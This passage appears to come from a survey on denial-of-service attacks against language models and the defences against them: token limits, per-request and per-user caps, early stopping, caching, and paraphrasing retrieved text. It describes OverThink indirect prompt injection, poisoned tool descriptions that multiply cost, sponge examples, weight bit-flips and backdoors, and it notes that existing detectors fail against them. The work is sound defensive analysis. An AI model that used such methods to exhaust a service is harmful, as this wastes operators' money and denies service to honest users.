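A token limit is the simplest defence, and it works even if nobody recognises the attack. Shumailov and colleagues propose measuring how much computation natural inputs use before release, then cutting off anything above a threshold. But a hard question can legitimately need as much computation as an attack. If ordinary answers take 500 tokens and hard ones 15,000, a limit of 20,000 allows both but still lets an attacker use 40 times the usual number of tokens. A limit of 2,000 reduces that to four times, but every hard question fails. A reasoning model can also reach the limit before it starts its answer, and the user may still have to pay for the failed attempt.

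The token limit also has to include hidden reasoning and apply to all replies combined, because a limit on each reply doesn't restrict the number of replies. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that altered only the descriptions of an agent's tools. It led agents through long chains of tool calls totaling more than 60,000 tokens and multiplied the cost of a request by up to 658.

A more flexible approach is to set a different limit for each request. Kumar and colleagues suggest using only the user's question to estimate how much reasoning a request needs, because a planted document could otherwise raise the estimate. This would suit factual questions but work less well for a request such as "Is this contract consistent?", where the difficulty is all in the document.

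Spending caps protect the operator from an unlimited bill, but they can help an attacker who wants to shut the service down. With a cap of $50 a day, an application can answer 10,000 questions at half a cent each. If a planted document raises the cost to 20 cents, the budget runs out after 250 questions. Separate caps for each user would stop one account from using up everyone's budget, though people who ask hard questions would reach theirs first. Per-user caps also don't help much when the attacker's document affects many honest users.

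Early stopping ends an answer when it no longer seems useful. Software can easily detect when a model repeats the same sentence, but the reasoning in an OverThink attack looks like steady progress on a real problem. A monitor would have to judge whether that problem is relevant to the user's question. If attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor could stop more legitimate answers than attacks. Rechecking a result, for example, can look like wasted effort even when it is how the model finds a mistake.

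Caching, which means storing an answer and reusing it when the same request is repeated, has little downside for honest users apart from the occasional outdated answer. Microsoft's translator appeared to use a cache, since sponge examples that had worked once became almost instant when repeated, but the search found new ones. Caching also won't stop a planted document from affecting many users if each asks a different question. It helps least with unusual, difficult questions, because nobody has asked them before.

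Operators can also screen retrieved text, but three existing detectors failed to flag any of Kumar and colleagues' attacks. Having a model paraphrase the text first worked better, reducing reasoning from about six times the normal amount to 1.5 times or less. Accuracy with paraphrasing was 40–50%, compared with 60% without an attack. All the accuracy figures are multiples of 10%, so the test may have included very few questions.

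### Whether this is an instruction-tuning attack

Yao and colleagues include denial of service among the instruction-tuning attacks because language models need a lot of computing resources, which attackers can use up with carefully written prompts. This explains why the attack matters, but not how it relates to instruction tuning. Their main example is the study of sponge examples, but neither RoBERTa nor the translation models in that study had been instruction-tuned. Those models were vulnerable because the number of tokens in their input or output could vary.

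OverThink, a form of indirect prompt injection, fits the class much better. It works because the model treats a planted problem as one it should solve. But the heavy computation depends on training the model to reason at length, which is separate from training it to follow instructions.

Gu and colleagues separate the cause of the excess computation from the way the attacker triggers it. A prompt can make a model write without stopping, but so can a retrieved document, poisoned training data or a change to as few as one to four bits in the stored weights. In the survey by Yao and colleagues, the poisoning would count as an adversarial attack, even though it has the same effect as the prompt. So would a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Researchers also call this denial of service, although it needn't use extra computation. NIST's availability objective covers all these cases,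 so it describes them better than the instruction-tuning class does.
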